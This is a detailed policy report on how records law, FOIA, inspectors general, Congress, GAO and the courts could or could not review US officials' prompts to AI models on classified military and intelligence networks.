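| Supplier | Limits beyond the law | Known means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | None |
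| OpenAI | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; human control of weapons and major decisions where the rules require it | Its own classifiers and cleared staff, with unspecified access |
| Google | Reported statement against some uses, with no veto | None reported |
| xAI | None | None reported |

A supplier without prohibitions of its own also has less reason to ask for the records. It might still want them to fix errors or to catch a foreign spy using a stolen login. But it would struggle to justify demanding the military's prompts to enforce a limit it had given up, and the department's own lawyers would decide whether a use was lawful.

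### Has the classified work moved?

In early March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The military was still using Claude in operations against Iran later that month. In an exchange published by his office, Senator Kelly cited testimony from the department's chief information officer that this use was "active right now". Michael replied that the department had stopped all updates from Anthropic and frozen the code. So while the military still depended on Claude, Anthropic had lost its remaining practical role in the deployment, which was to supply new versions.

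Harlow told Lin in July that the department would finish the removal by 30 September, about four weeks after the original limit. Reporting from the same period also indicated that all classified AI work would leave Anthropic by October. Both were forecasts, so neither establishes that the last copy of Claude has gone. Anthropic itself might not know. Its lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Lin that the company had only limited, second-hand information about how far agencies were winding down their use.

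Some work may even have moved to Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the department, started deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. When she asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, Harlow objected that the answer would require confidential information. Most of the military's classified work has probably moved to other suppliers, but some may not have.

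### When Microsoft investigated a military customer

A vendor can sometimes discover misuse without any right to read the customer's data. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had announced that May that it had looked into the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence that they had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged then that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

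After the August reports, Microsoft brought in outside lawyers for a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off some of the services for one unit. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and had not opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

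Billing records and emails were therefore enough for Microsoft to confirm an allegation and act on it, but only after journalists had told the company what to look for. Its first review had missed the problem.

Much of this would be difficult to repeat on an American classified network. A source who described classified work to a reporter could go to prison. Microsoft was dealing with a foreign customer on its commercial cloud. A company that cut off the Pentagon would be defying its own government and might be designated a supply chain risk. Still, the host of a classified cloud presumably keeps some business records, such as how much storage and computing each customer pays for. Its cleared staff might be able to use them to confirm part of a specific allegation without reading any prompts.

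### Does a cleared contractor count as an outside reviewer?

An outside reviewer has to be able to examine usage records without answering to the executive branch. A cleared developer doesn't meet that standard because the executive branch grants its staff their clearances and can withdraw them, decides which records they need to know about, and pays the company. Since September, a court ruling has also let the executive branch exclude a supplier for enforcing limits that the branch considers unacceptable. Better contract terms could give the developer access to more records, but it would still depend on the executive branch.

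Cleared contractors are still better than nobody. They have a different employer from the officials they work with, and some are likely to have strong views about misuse, given that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. A researcher who saw the 200 profiles could object, ask for a transfer or resign, and her presence might make an analyst's superiors more careful. But she couldn't publish what she had seen or take it to her own company's board without the department's permission. People outside the executive branch could learn what she knew only if they had a legal right to hear it.

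## Must agencies keep the records?

A legal right to see a record is of little use if an agency has already deleted it. The Federal Records Act governs what federal agencies, including the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, must keep. The Presidential Records Act governs what the President, the Vice President and their closest staff must keep. Neither law exempts classified material, but both leave many decisions to the officials whose conduct the records would show.

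### What counts as a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and preserve adequate documentation of their decisions, policies and essential transactions. Information must meet two conditions to count as a record. First, the agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the government's activities or for its informational value. Almost anything an official types on a work computer meets the first condition, so whether it is a record usually depends on the second.

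The National Archives, the executive agency in charge of federal recordkeeping, applies this definition to AI in a memorandum of 21 August 2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. In its view, using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. It lists six relevant circumstances: whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or must keep it for business or legal reasons. The Archives doesn't explain how to weigh these or how many are enough, and each agency has "principal responsibility" for deciding.

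Whether an agency must keep a text can also depend on where it is stored. If ChatGPT or Claude produces a reply and the platform merely stores it, the agency has not necessarily "received" it. The agency would receive the reply if someone captured it in an agency system and used it for official purposes. Some of the replies that OpenAI stores for users of ChatGPT FedRAMP could therefore fall outside the Act. The prompts are harder to exclude on this ground because a federal employee made them.

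### Audit trails and the off switch

The Archives uses "audit trail" to mean both the history of queries and results that a product offers its user and an agency's log of what staff do on their work devices. An agency can log all of its employees' AI use without creating a federal record, because "mere retention of the audit trail within the AI system" does not make it one. The trail becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it to conduct an investigation.

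The memorandum includes two scenarios. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform questions while exploring topics for a white paper. She turns on the audit trail in case she needs to return to this early research, but the focus of her assignment changes. She never captures the questions and answers in an agency system, shares them or uses them, so they are probably not records. In the second, an agency keeps an audit trail of all its employees' use of its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of using resources inappropriately, so it stores that person's trail for a certain period and investigates. The agency's filing rules require it to keep audit trail reports of this kind in the case file, so the trail becomes a federal record.

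Both answers seem right, but in the second scenario somebody inside the agency was already suspicious. Until someone is suspicious, the trail may not be a record, and an agency can delete non-records without a schedule from the Archives. If the head of an agency had ordered the profiles of 200 citizens, the security department would have little reason to investigate, and the trail could be gone by the time anyone else asked for it.

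The Archives also notes that some new models let users turn the audit trail on or off. If an employee turns it on only to refresh her memory, the trail is probably a personal file. The Archives doesn't address an employee who turns it off to avoid leaving evidence, and it doesn't advise agencies to remove the option. The agency would still have to document its decisions, but it might do so in a short memo that omits the questions an official asked the model.

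### How soon an agency can destroy a record

An agency can destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the Archives has approved. An approved schedule may allow the agency to destroy AI material very soon if the material is a transitory or intermediary record. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and a prompt that produces a report fits that description fairly well. The report follows the schedule for reports of its kind, whether or not AI helped to write it.

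System logs have their own terms, which the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) sets out.

| Material | When an agency may destroy it |
|---|---|
| Transitory record | When no longer needed |
| Intermediary record | Once the later record exists |
| Access logs, ordinary system (item 030) | When business use ceases |
| Access logs, system needing "special accountability" (item 031) | Six years after a password change or the end of the user's account |
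| Full copies of network traffic (item 035) | After 72 hours |
| Cybersecurity event logs (item 036) | After 30 months |

Agencies may keep the material in the last three rows for longer if they have a business use for it.

Systems that need special accountability are those that hold highly sensitive information and are potentially vulnerable to attack. A classified AI service would seem to qualify, but the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) leaves that decision to each agency. Suppose an analyst's account on such a service closed in June 2028. If the agency had decided that the service needed special accountability, and the six-year retention period ran from the account's closure, it would have to keep her access logs until June 2034. If it had put the service in the ordinary category, it could destroy the logs once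 it no longer needed them.

Even six years of access logs might reveal little about misuse. They include login files and system usage files, which could show that the analyst used the model for most of a day. But the schedule excludes a system's data and content, so an agency would normally need a different schedule for the text of her questions. Full copies of network traffic might contain that text if it was unencrypted, but an agency can delete them after three days.

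The executive branch also enforces these rules. Under the Act, an agency head who learns that someone has unlawfully destroyed records, or is about to, must notify the Archivist, who runs the National Archives. Any lawsuit to recover the records goes through the attorney general.

### One prompt, two outcomes

Suppose the analyst works for a military command. On a Secret network, she gives a model the 200 profiles and asks it to rank the people by how likely they are to organise protests against a planned deployment. She might put the ranking in a memo, which her commander relies on to order closer monitoring of the top 20. Or she might read the ranking, never use it and tell nobody.

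| The Archives' test | Ranking informs the commander's decision | Ranking goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Used in official business? | Yes | Doubtful, since she never used the result |
| Relied on in a decision? | Yes | No |
| Shared with others? | The ranking, yes; the prompt, only if she passed it on | No |
| Integrated into agency systems? | Yes, once she files the memo | Unclear, if only the AI application stores it |
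| Under the agency's control? | Yes | Probably |
| Needed for business or legal reasons? | Probably | Probably not, unless another rule applies |
| Likely result | Federal record | Non-record |

If the ranking informs the decision, the memo and the ranking in it are federal records. The prompt is probably a record too if the agency saved it in its own system, because the analyst used it for an official purpose. But the agency could call the prompt an intermediary record and destroy it once the memo existed. If the memo described the 20 people only as "persons of security interest", the prompt would be the clearest evidence that the model had picked them out as likely protesters.

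The agency could also reasonably decide to keep the prompt. The Archives says that agencies' policies on AI material must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. Those are good reasons to keep the prompt, but the agency would be applying them to its own conduct.

If the analyst never shares the ranking, her prompt resembles the abandoned white paper research, and the agency could probably delete it at any time. But she may already have broken the law by compiling the profiles, and the prompt could be the best evidence of that. The Federal Records Act is mainly meant to document what an agency does, so it is poorly suited to catching an employee who keeps the results to herself.

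Many real cases will fall between these two. The analyst might tell her commander about the ranking aloud and file nothing. Agencies must document substantive decisions they make orally, so a record of the monitoring order should exist, but it might not mention the model.

### When security rules still require a log

An agency cannot always delete a non-record, because other rules may require it to keep the same information. On a classified network, monitoring software may log an analyst's prompt, and the audit rules for national security systems govern how long agencies keep those logs. Security staff might therefore have to keep a copy of the prompt even if the analyst was free to delete hers.

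Those rules may even turn the log into a federal record. The August memorandum applies the access-log schedule to logs that an agency has incorporated into its systems and uses in agency business. Checking logs for misuse every week, as the intelligence standard requires, looks like agency business, so an agency that did this would struggle to argue that it was merely retaining them. Perversely, an agency that collected logs and never read them would have a better excuse for deleting them.

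The 30-month retention period in the table comes from OMB's 2021 memorandum. The memorandum was never binding on national security systems, but agencies may use its schedule for them.

A party that reasonably expects litigation has a separate duty to preserve relevant evidence. The National Archives says its guidance does not set policy on security or legal discovery, so an official who deleted a prompt because it was not a federal record could still be breaking a security rule or destroying evidence.

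### The dispute over the Archives' position

In *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published online in Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn that agencies effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight if they fail to create records of their AI interactions. This is a serious problem for the memorandum, because an agency can avoid creating many of those records by doing nothing, leaving the audit trail uncaptured and letting staff turn off their own record-keeping.

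The Archives also has a reasonable case, starting with the volume of prompts. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that an official counted more than 3.4 million users of AI across the government in May. If each of them sent ten prompts every working day, the government would produce about 8.5 billion prompts a year. Most would presumably be requests to shorten an email or fix a spreadsheet. Reviewing them all to decide which had lasting value would be impractical, and keeping them all forever would add to the danger of surveillance.

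The memorandum also follows how agencies treat rough notes. If an official writes down some options, shows nobody and throws the paper away, the notes are normally a personal file or other non-record. It would be odd to preserve the same thoughts permanently because she typed them into a chatbot. It also makes sense for each agency to decide which prompts it needs to keep, since a prompt that matters greatly at an agency that grants asylum may be trivial at one that maintains parks.

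A prompt is less like a rough note when the model works as an agent, because it can lead the model to search a travel database or assemble 200 profiles. A prompt that starts a search of people's private information is closer to an instruction to a clerk, and that instruction matters even if nobody uses the result.

The US Army has a stricter rule. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) describes a memo of 26 August 2025 that requires the owners of Army systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. The Archives' memorandum, issued a year later, does not prevent agencies from keeping more than the minimum. Because the Army makes system owners responsible, retention does not depend on each soldier remembering to save a conversation.

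The volume of prompts is a better reason to delete routine ones quickly than to exclude them from the Act. An agency could delete most prompts after a month but keep them for several years if they come from systems that search personal data. The memorandum allows such a policy but does not require it.

### Who controls White House records

The Presidential Records Act defines records more broadly, covering documentary materials, including electronic ones, that the President, the Vice President or their immediate staff create or receive in carrying out their official duties. The Act excludes purely private material, but it has no separate test of whether something is "appropriate for preservation". If a President asked a chatbot about a military operation, the conversation would probably qualify even if he ignored the answer. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have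 to be preserved as presidential records* that Donald Trump's own chatbot use has made this a current question. In October, two senior House Democrats asked for a briefing covering how the White House retains such material.

The public owns these records, but the President controls them during his term. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), he may dispose of records that lack administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, but he must first obtain the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist thinks the records may be of special interest to Congress, or that consulting Congress would be in the public interest, the Archivist must notify Congress and the President must wait at least 60 days. After that, he can destroy them even if the Archivist objects.

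The Archivist takes control of the President's records when the President leaves office. Most records become open to public requests within five years, but a departing President can restrict some categories, including national defence and foreign policy material, for up to 12 years.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, declared the Act unconstitutional. The opinion advised Trump that he "need not further comply", according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the groups that sued. The next day, the White House Counsel issued guidance that still told staff to preserve work material and barred them from permanently deleting anything saved on official laptops. But it told them to keep text messages only if these were the sole record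 of a decision or action, or held information not available elsewhere.

On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act likely constitutional. In *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (2026), he ordered the White House Office, the Vice President's office and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to comply in full from 26 May. The National Security Council, which coordinates military and intelligence policy for the President, must also comply, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*.

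The order does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally. The Daily Record (2026) quotes Bates as writing that a court generally cannot issue such an order against a President performing his official duties, but that staff must still preserve any records he passes to them. The order would therefore not cover a conversation that Trump had with a chatbot on his own phone and showed to nobody. Bates had already identified records on personal devices and records that the President creates himself as being at substantial risk.

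His order also stops staff from using unofficial messaging accounts, such as Signal, for presidential records unless they copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. That rule may not cover conversations on a private chatbot account, even if they are presidential records, because the Act defines electronic messages as those that people use to communicate with other individuals.

The government appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that on 16 October the judges pressed the government's lawyer to identify any limit on the President's authority over his own work documents. The D.C. Circuit has not yet ruled. For now, a preliminary order requires most White House staff to follow the Act, but the appeals court could overturn that order.

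### Why the public can't request classified prompts

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Some transparency advocates think those records should include conversations with AI. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that a chatbot's answer depends partly on the prompt, so the public is entitled to see the prompt just as it is entitled to know who helps shape policy. The Army's memo requires system owners to keep prompts that are government records so staff can respond to FOIA requests.

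A FOIA request can fail for reasons other than secrecy. FOIA does not require an agency to create a record or recover one it has destroyed. The agency may also be unable to search text that a company holds. Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, raised this problem in the center's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), after the Department of Homeland Security agreed to a clause that referred to OpenAI's record storage.

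FOIA's first exemption usually lets agencies withhold records of classified use. It covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. The exemption applies to the information and not to the network, so an unclassified prompt typed on a Secret network is not automatically exempt. But officials use classified networks mainly to work with classified documents, and a prompt that repeats classified information from a document is as classified as that document.

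The agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. A person who asked for every prompt about protesters might receive pages showing little except dates. The agency could also refuse to confirm or deny that it had any such prompts, if admitting they existed would reveal a secret. Even an unclassified prompt might be exempt if it was part of officials' private deliberations before a decision.

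A requester who is refused records can sue, and a judge may inspect the documents privately, but judges usually defer to an agency's explanation of why disclosure would be harmful. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. An outsider would struggle to prove a violation because the evidence might be in the withheld prompts.

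Waiting for the records to be declassified is unlikely to work either. The same order automatically declassifies records after 25 years, with exceptions, but only if they have permanent historical value. Access logs are temporary records, and an agency could treat a prompt as an intermediary record and delete it the day the analyst finished the memo it was used for.

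## Can inspectors general, Congress or the courts read classified records?

Inspectors general, congressional committees and judges can all read classified records, and sometimes do, because each has legal powers that ordinary FOIA requesters lack. But when the records are sensitive enough, the executive branch can usually refuse access, delay it or set the terms. None of them is publicly known to have read officials' prompts to a frontier model on a classified network.

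### Inspectors general, and who can stop them

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside it, and reports to the agency's head and Congress. The law entitles inspectors general to all of their agency's records unless another statute specifically limits their access. They can also subpoena documents from contractors, so if Palantir held the only copy of an application's history, the Pentagon's inspector general could demand it. Their investigators often already have clearances, and can start without showing that anyone was harmed. Of all the reviewers, they are probably the most likely to find the profiles of 200 citizens.

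However, the Secretary of War can forbid the Pentagon's inspector general to open or finish some inquiries, see the information they require or issue a subpoena, if he determines that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code puts the inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an inquiry requires certain kinds of information, including sensitive operational plans, intelligence and counterintelligence matters, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Much of what officials type into a model on a Secret network would fit one of these categories.

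The Secretary can't stop an inquiry in complete secrecy. The inspector general must tell several congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons. Congress would not get the records through these notices.

The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. The director can block an inquiry to protect "vital" national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The Secretary of Energy can withhold certain nuclear and intelligence material from that department's inspector general, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*. The Secretary of Homeland Security can halt inquiries on several security grounds, under a section that PolicyRisk also reproduces. GAO wrote *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit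 Inspector General Activities* (2009) in response to lawmakers who feared that agency heads might misuse these powers.

Formal vetoes seem to be rare. A President can instead remove an inspector general, and on 24 January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) lists such changes as part of a wider erosion of oversight within the executive branch.

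Some serious investigation continued after the dismissals. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office, under an acting head, reported that Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry. Hegseth did not block it, but he declined to be interviewed. Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the investigators relied partly on a transcript in *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. An official's conversation with a model would be harder to reconstruct because no other person would have been in it.

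In 2022 the same office reviewed how officials monitored contracts for Project Maven, a military program that uses AI to analyse drone footage and other imagery. It has published nothing comparable on what officials ask frontier models.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was set up to check that the government's counterterrorism work respects Americans' rights. It can see any agency's classified records except those the agency considers related to covert action (secret operations abroad in which the United States hides its role). The board could probably investigate the 200 profiles if the analyst's superiors had described the people as possible terrorists, but the subject might fall outside its remit if they had called them likely protesters.

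The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lacks a quorum, so it can't open or close projects, though its staff can continue work that it approved earlier, according to The Record. A quorum requires three of the board's five members. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, both of whom Trump had nominated in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also left. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that she was fired too, while The Record reports that she had already planned to go. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican.

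Williams has argued that the board is in a stronger position than when it lacked a quorum in the past. Before losing its quorum, it adopted a policy that lets staff publish reports as long as one member remains. In April 2026 the staff published a report that largely praised Section 702, a law that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups doubted the findings, given who had been removed. The policy keeps old projects going, but it doesn't help with uses of AI that began after the board lost its quorum.

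LeBlanc and Felten won their case in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling in July while the government appealed. Their prospects worsened on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the court to side with the board. Even with all five members, the board would still be part of the executive branch, and presidents may now be able to fire any member whose questions they dislike.

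In 2022, the Pentagon also chose an office to oversee its responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office may have hired more people since then, but even ten could read only a tiny sample of what GenAI.mil's users ask.

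### What Congress is entitled to know

Congress is the most promising outside reviewer because its members don't answer to the President and don't need security clearances, though their staff need them.

The National Security Act requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures, and to report illegal activities promptly. Agencies must also give the committees any material they request about intelligence activities. Both duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. For some covert actions, the President can limit the initial notice to eight congressional leaders.

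In practice, these duties give committees briefings and reports, not direct access to the agency's audit trail. The agency first judges which activities are significant, and officials who saw nothing wrong with ranking likely protesters would have no reason to mention it. They might not consider it an intelligence activity. A military command could call it "force protection", the work of keeping troops and bases safe. It would then fall mainly under the armed services committees and different reporting rules.

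A committee could ask for more, such as every prompt in which a command's analysts named an American who was not under investigation. It would probably have to rely on the command to run that search and to know who was under investigation.

### Subpoenas that take years

A congressional committee can subpoena records that an agency won't hand over. If officials still refuse, Congress has only weak ways to enforce the subpoena. The House or Senate can refer them for prosecution for contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold information because the President has claimed executive privilege. Either chamber could in theory detain someone itself, though neither has done so since the 1930s.

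The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but that can take years. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after the two sides settled and more than four months after the President he had served left office. By then, a prompt that an agency may delete within days would be gone, unless someone had ordered the agency to preserve it.

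A subpoena to a company avoids some of this, since companies have no executive privilege, but the government can still intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters requesting warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule that either side had an absolute right to win and told them to negotiate. It later set terms under which the subcommittee's staff could check a small sample of unedited memos. A committee that subpoenaed Amazon or Palantir for classified prompts would probably face a similar court fight, and if the records were on a government network, the companies would be less free than AT&T was to hand them over.

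Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) notes that they will be able to subpoena records and compel testimony once the new House meets in January 2027. They will also have a say over spending. Refusing to fund a programme until the department produces its logs may work better than a lawsuit, if the House is willing to hold up money for the military.

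### The letter about the President's chatbot

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to President Trump on 28 October 2026 to try to find out how he uses AI, but they had no power to compel an answer. They told him that any prompts he or his staff had given to chatbots as part of their official duties, and the replies, belong to the United States and must be preserved (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026).

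House Democrats demanded that Trump preserve Grok chats after TIME reported on an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. An official who was there said that Trump spent hours asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). He also reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. Trump may have asked the question out of curiosity after making up his mind.

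Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they wanted it to cover how long the White House keeps prompts and replies, its contracts with vendors, who can access the data, how it detects violations, and any past incidents that raised concerns. They also asked about limits on giving chatbots classified information.

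The two congressmen took their evidence from the press. Besides the Grok story, they cited a CNN report that the military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an intelligence report's author relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the ship's cargo, and a Bloomberg investigation that attributed an American strike on an Iranian school partly to overreliance on AI. Government systems may still hold prompts and replies that would help explain both episodes, if those accounts are right, but the congressmen did not cite any.

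The only known response is from a White House official, who told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (quoted in Kimmins, 2026, *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). The statement doesn't establish whether anyone still has the Grok session, or whether the White House counts it as a required record, which is uncertain because the administration argues that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. The deadline passed with no public sign of a briefing.

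Raskin and Garcia could ask but not subpoena, because a committee's subpoenas come from its chair or a majority vote and their party was in the minority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in 2017 that individual members, including the senior minority members of committees, have no authority of their own to conduct oversight. An old statute seems to help minority members by requiring agencies to give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee who request it. The D.C. Circuit allowed Democrats to sue under that law in 2020, but they dropped the case after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court then vacated the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The statute covers executive agencies, so it would probably not apply to the President's own office.

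Garcia is the incoming Oversight chairman, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026), and Raskin was in line to lead Judiciary. From January they could follow the letter with subpoenas. If the conversation took place on an ordinary Grok account, xAI might hold a copy, which would be much easier to get from the company than from the White House. Trump could still challenge the subpoenas in court, since the Supreme Court decided in 2020 that judges must weigh the separation of powers when a committee seeks a president's personal information from a third party. Even before any subpoena, anyone in the White House who deleted the chats after receiving the letter would find it hard to plead ignorance.

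### What Congress's auditors can see

GAO is part of the legislative branch, and many of its auditors have clearances. It regularly reads classified Pentagon documents and issues both classified and public reports. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, which an inspector general cannot easily do to their own agency.

GAO's rights to records weaken as the work gets closer to intelligence. It can't sue for records about activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The President or the White House budget director can also block a suit over certain deliberative or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with GAO but generally not give it information for reviews of core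 intelligence work, including collection and analysis. An NSA analyst's prompts would almost certainly count as analysis, though a logistics officer's prompts on a Secret military network might not.

GAO has used its access to review how agencies buy AI, though not to read prompts. In a 2026 review of several agencies, it recommended that the Pentagon and three others systematically collect lessons from their purchases, and all four agreed. Its auditors can also get documents that a Secretary would probably prefer to keep internal. In a separate review of weapons testing, they read a memo in which Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. If a committee requested the work, GAO would be well placed to ask for a similar document, such as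 any order setting out who may read or delete a classified model's logs.

Congress could fill some of these gaps in the defence and intelligence authorisation acts it normally passes each year. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to create a team to assess and oversee the AI models it uses. That could improve testing before deployment, but testing a model is different from keeping and reviewing officials' prompts. A duty to keep prompts for a fixed period and to tell a committee when someone disables logging would give Congress something specific to enforce.

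### Why the 200 citizens would struggle to sue

Federal judges can read classified material without a clearance, in private if necessary, and the President can't fire them, but getting a case before one is difficult.

A person who sues must have "standing", which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In 1972 the Supreme Court heard a complaint similar to the case of the 200 profiles. The Army had been collecting information on civilians' political activities, and people sued because they said this discouraged them from speaking out. They lost five to four because they had not shown a specific harm beyond their fear of the programme. In 2013, by the same margin, the court rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups over foreign surveillance because they could not show that the government would intercept their own calls.

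The 200 citizens would have to prove they were on the list, and the best proof would be in the usage records they were suing to see. Their case would be stronger if someone leaked the list, or if the profiling had a visible effect, such as agents turning up at their homes.

If plaintiffs did establish standing, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must personally review the matter and claim that disclosure would endanger national security. A judge who agrees excludes the evidence, and may dismiss the case if it can't proceed without that evidence.

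Judges sometimes exclude evidence without reading it. In the leading case, from 1953, three widows sued over a military plane crash in Georgia, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report even though no judge had read it. The report, which came to light decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret, although a later court declined to find that the Air Force had committed fraud. Judges today often examine such material privately, but they still tend to defer to the executive about what is dangerous to disclose. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a surveillance law that provides for private judicial review does not displace the state secrets privilege. The plaintiffs were Muslims in California who said that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion.

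When someone challenges an agency's decision as unlawful or arbitrary, the judge normally looks only at the "administrative record", the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The agency assembles that record itself. A commander's memo would probably be in it, but the agency could leave out the prompt behind the memo as preliminary material, and judges rarely order agencies to look for more without strong evidence of bad faith. Anthropic's case didn't reveal what was in the logs either, because Judge Lin relied on sworn statements.

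Criminal trials offer better access. If prosecutors charged the analyst with misusing a database, her lawyers could demand classified evidence that helped her defence, such as a prompt proving she was following orders. A judge would read it and decide whether to give them the original or an unclassified summary. But the government can drop a prosecution to avoid disclosing secrets, and it is unlikely to bring one if its own leaders gave the orders.

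### Staff who report what they saw

Each of these reviewers works better with a tip, which will often come from someone with a clearance. The U.S. Code has a procedure for staff of four defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA, who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. The procedure also covers contractors, and people who have left if their complaint concerns their time there.

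The employee takes the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint is rejected or distorted can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The agency therefore learns of the complaint before Congress does, but does not necessarily learn who made it. Inspectors general may not reveal a complainant's identity without consent unless that is unavoidable, and the law forbids reprisals unless the complainant knowingly lied or disregarded the truth.

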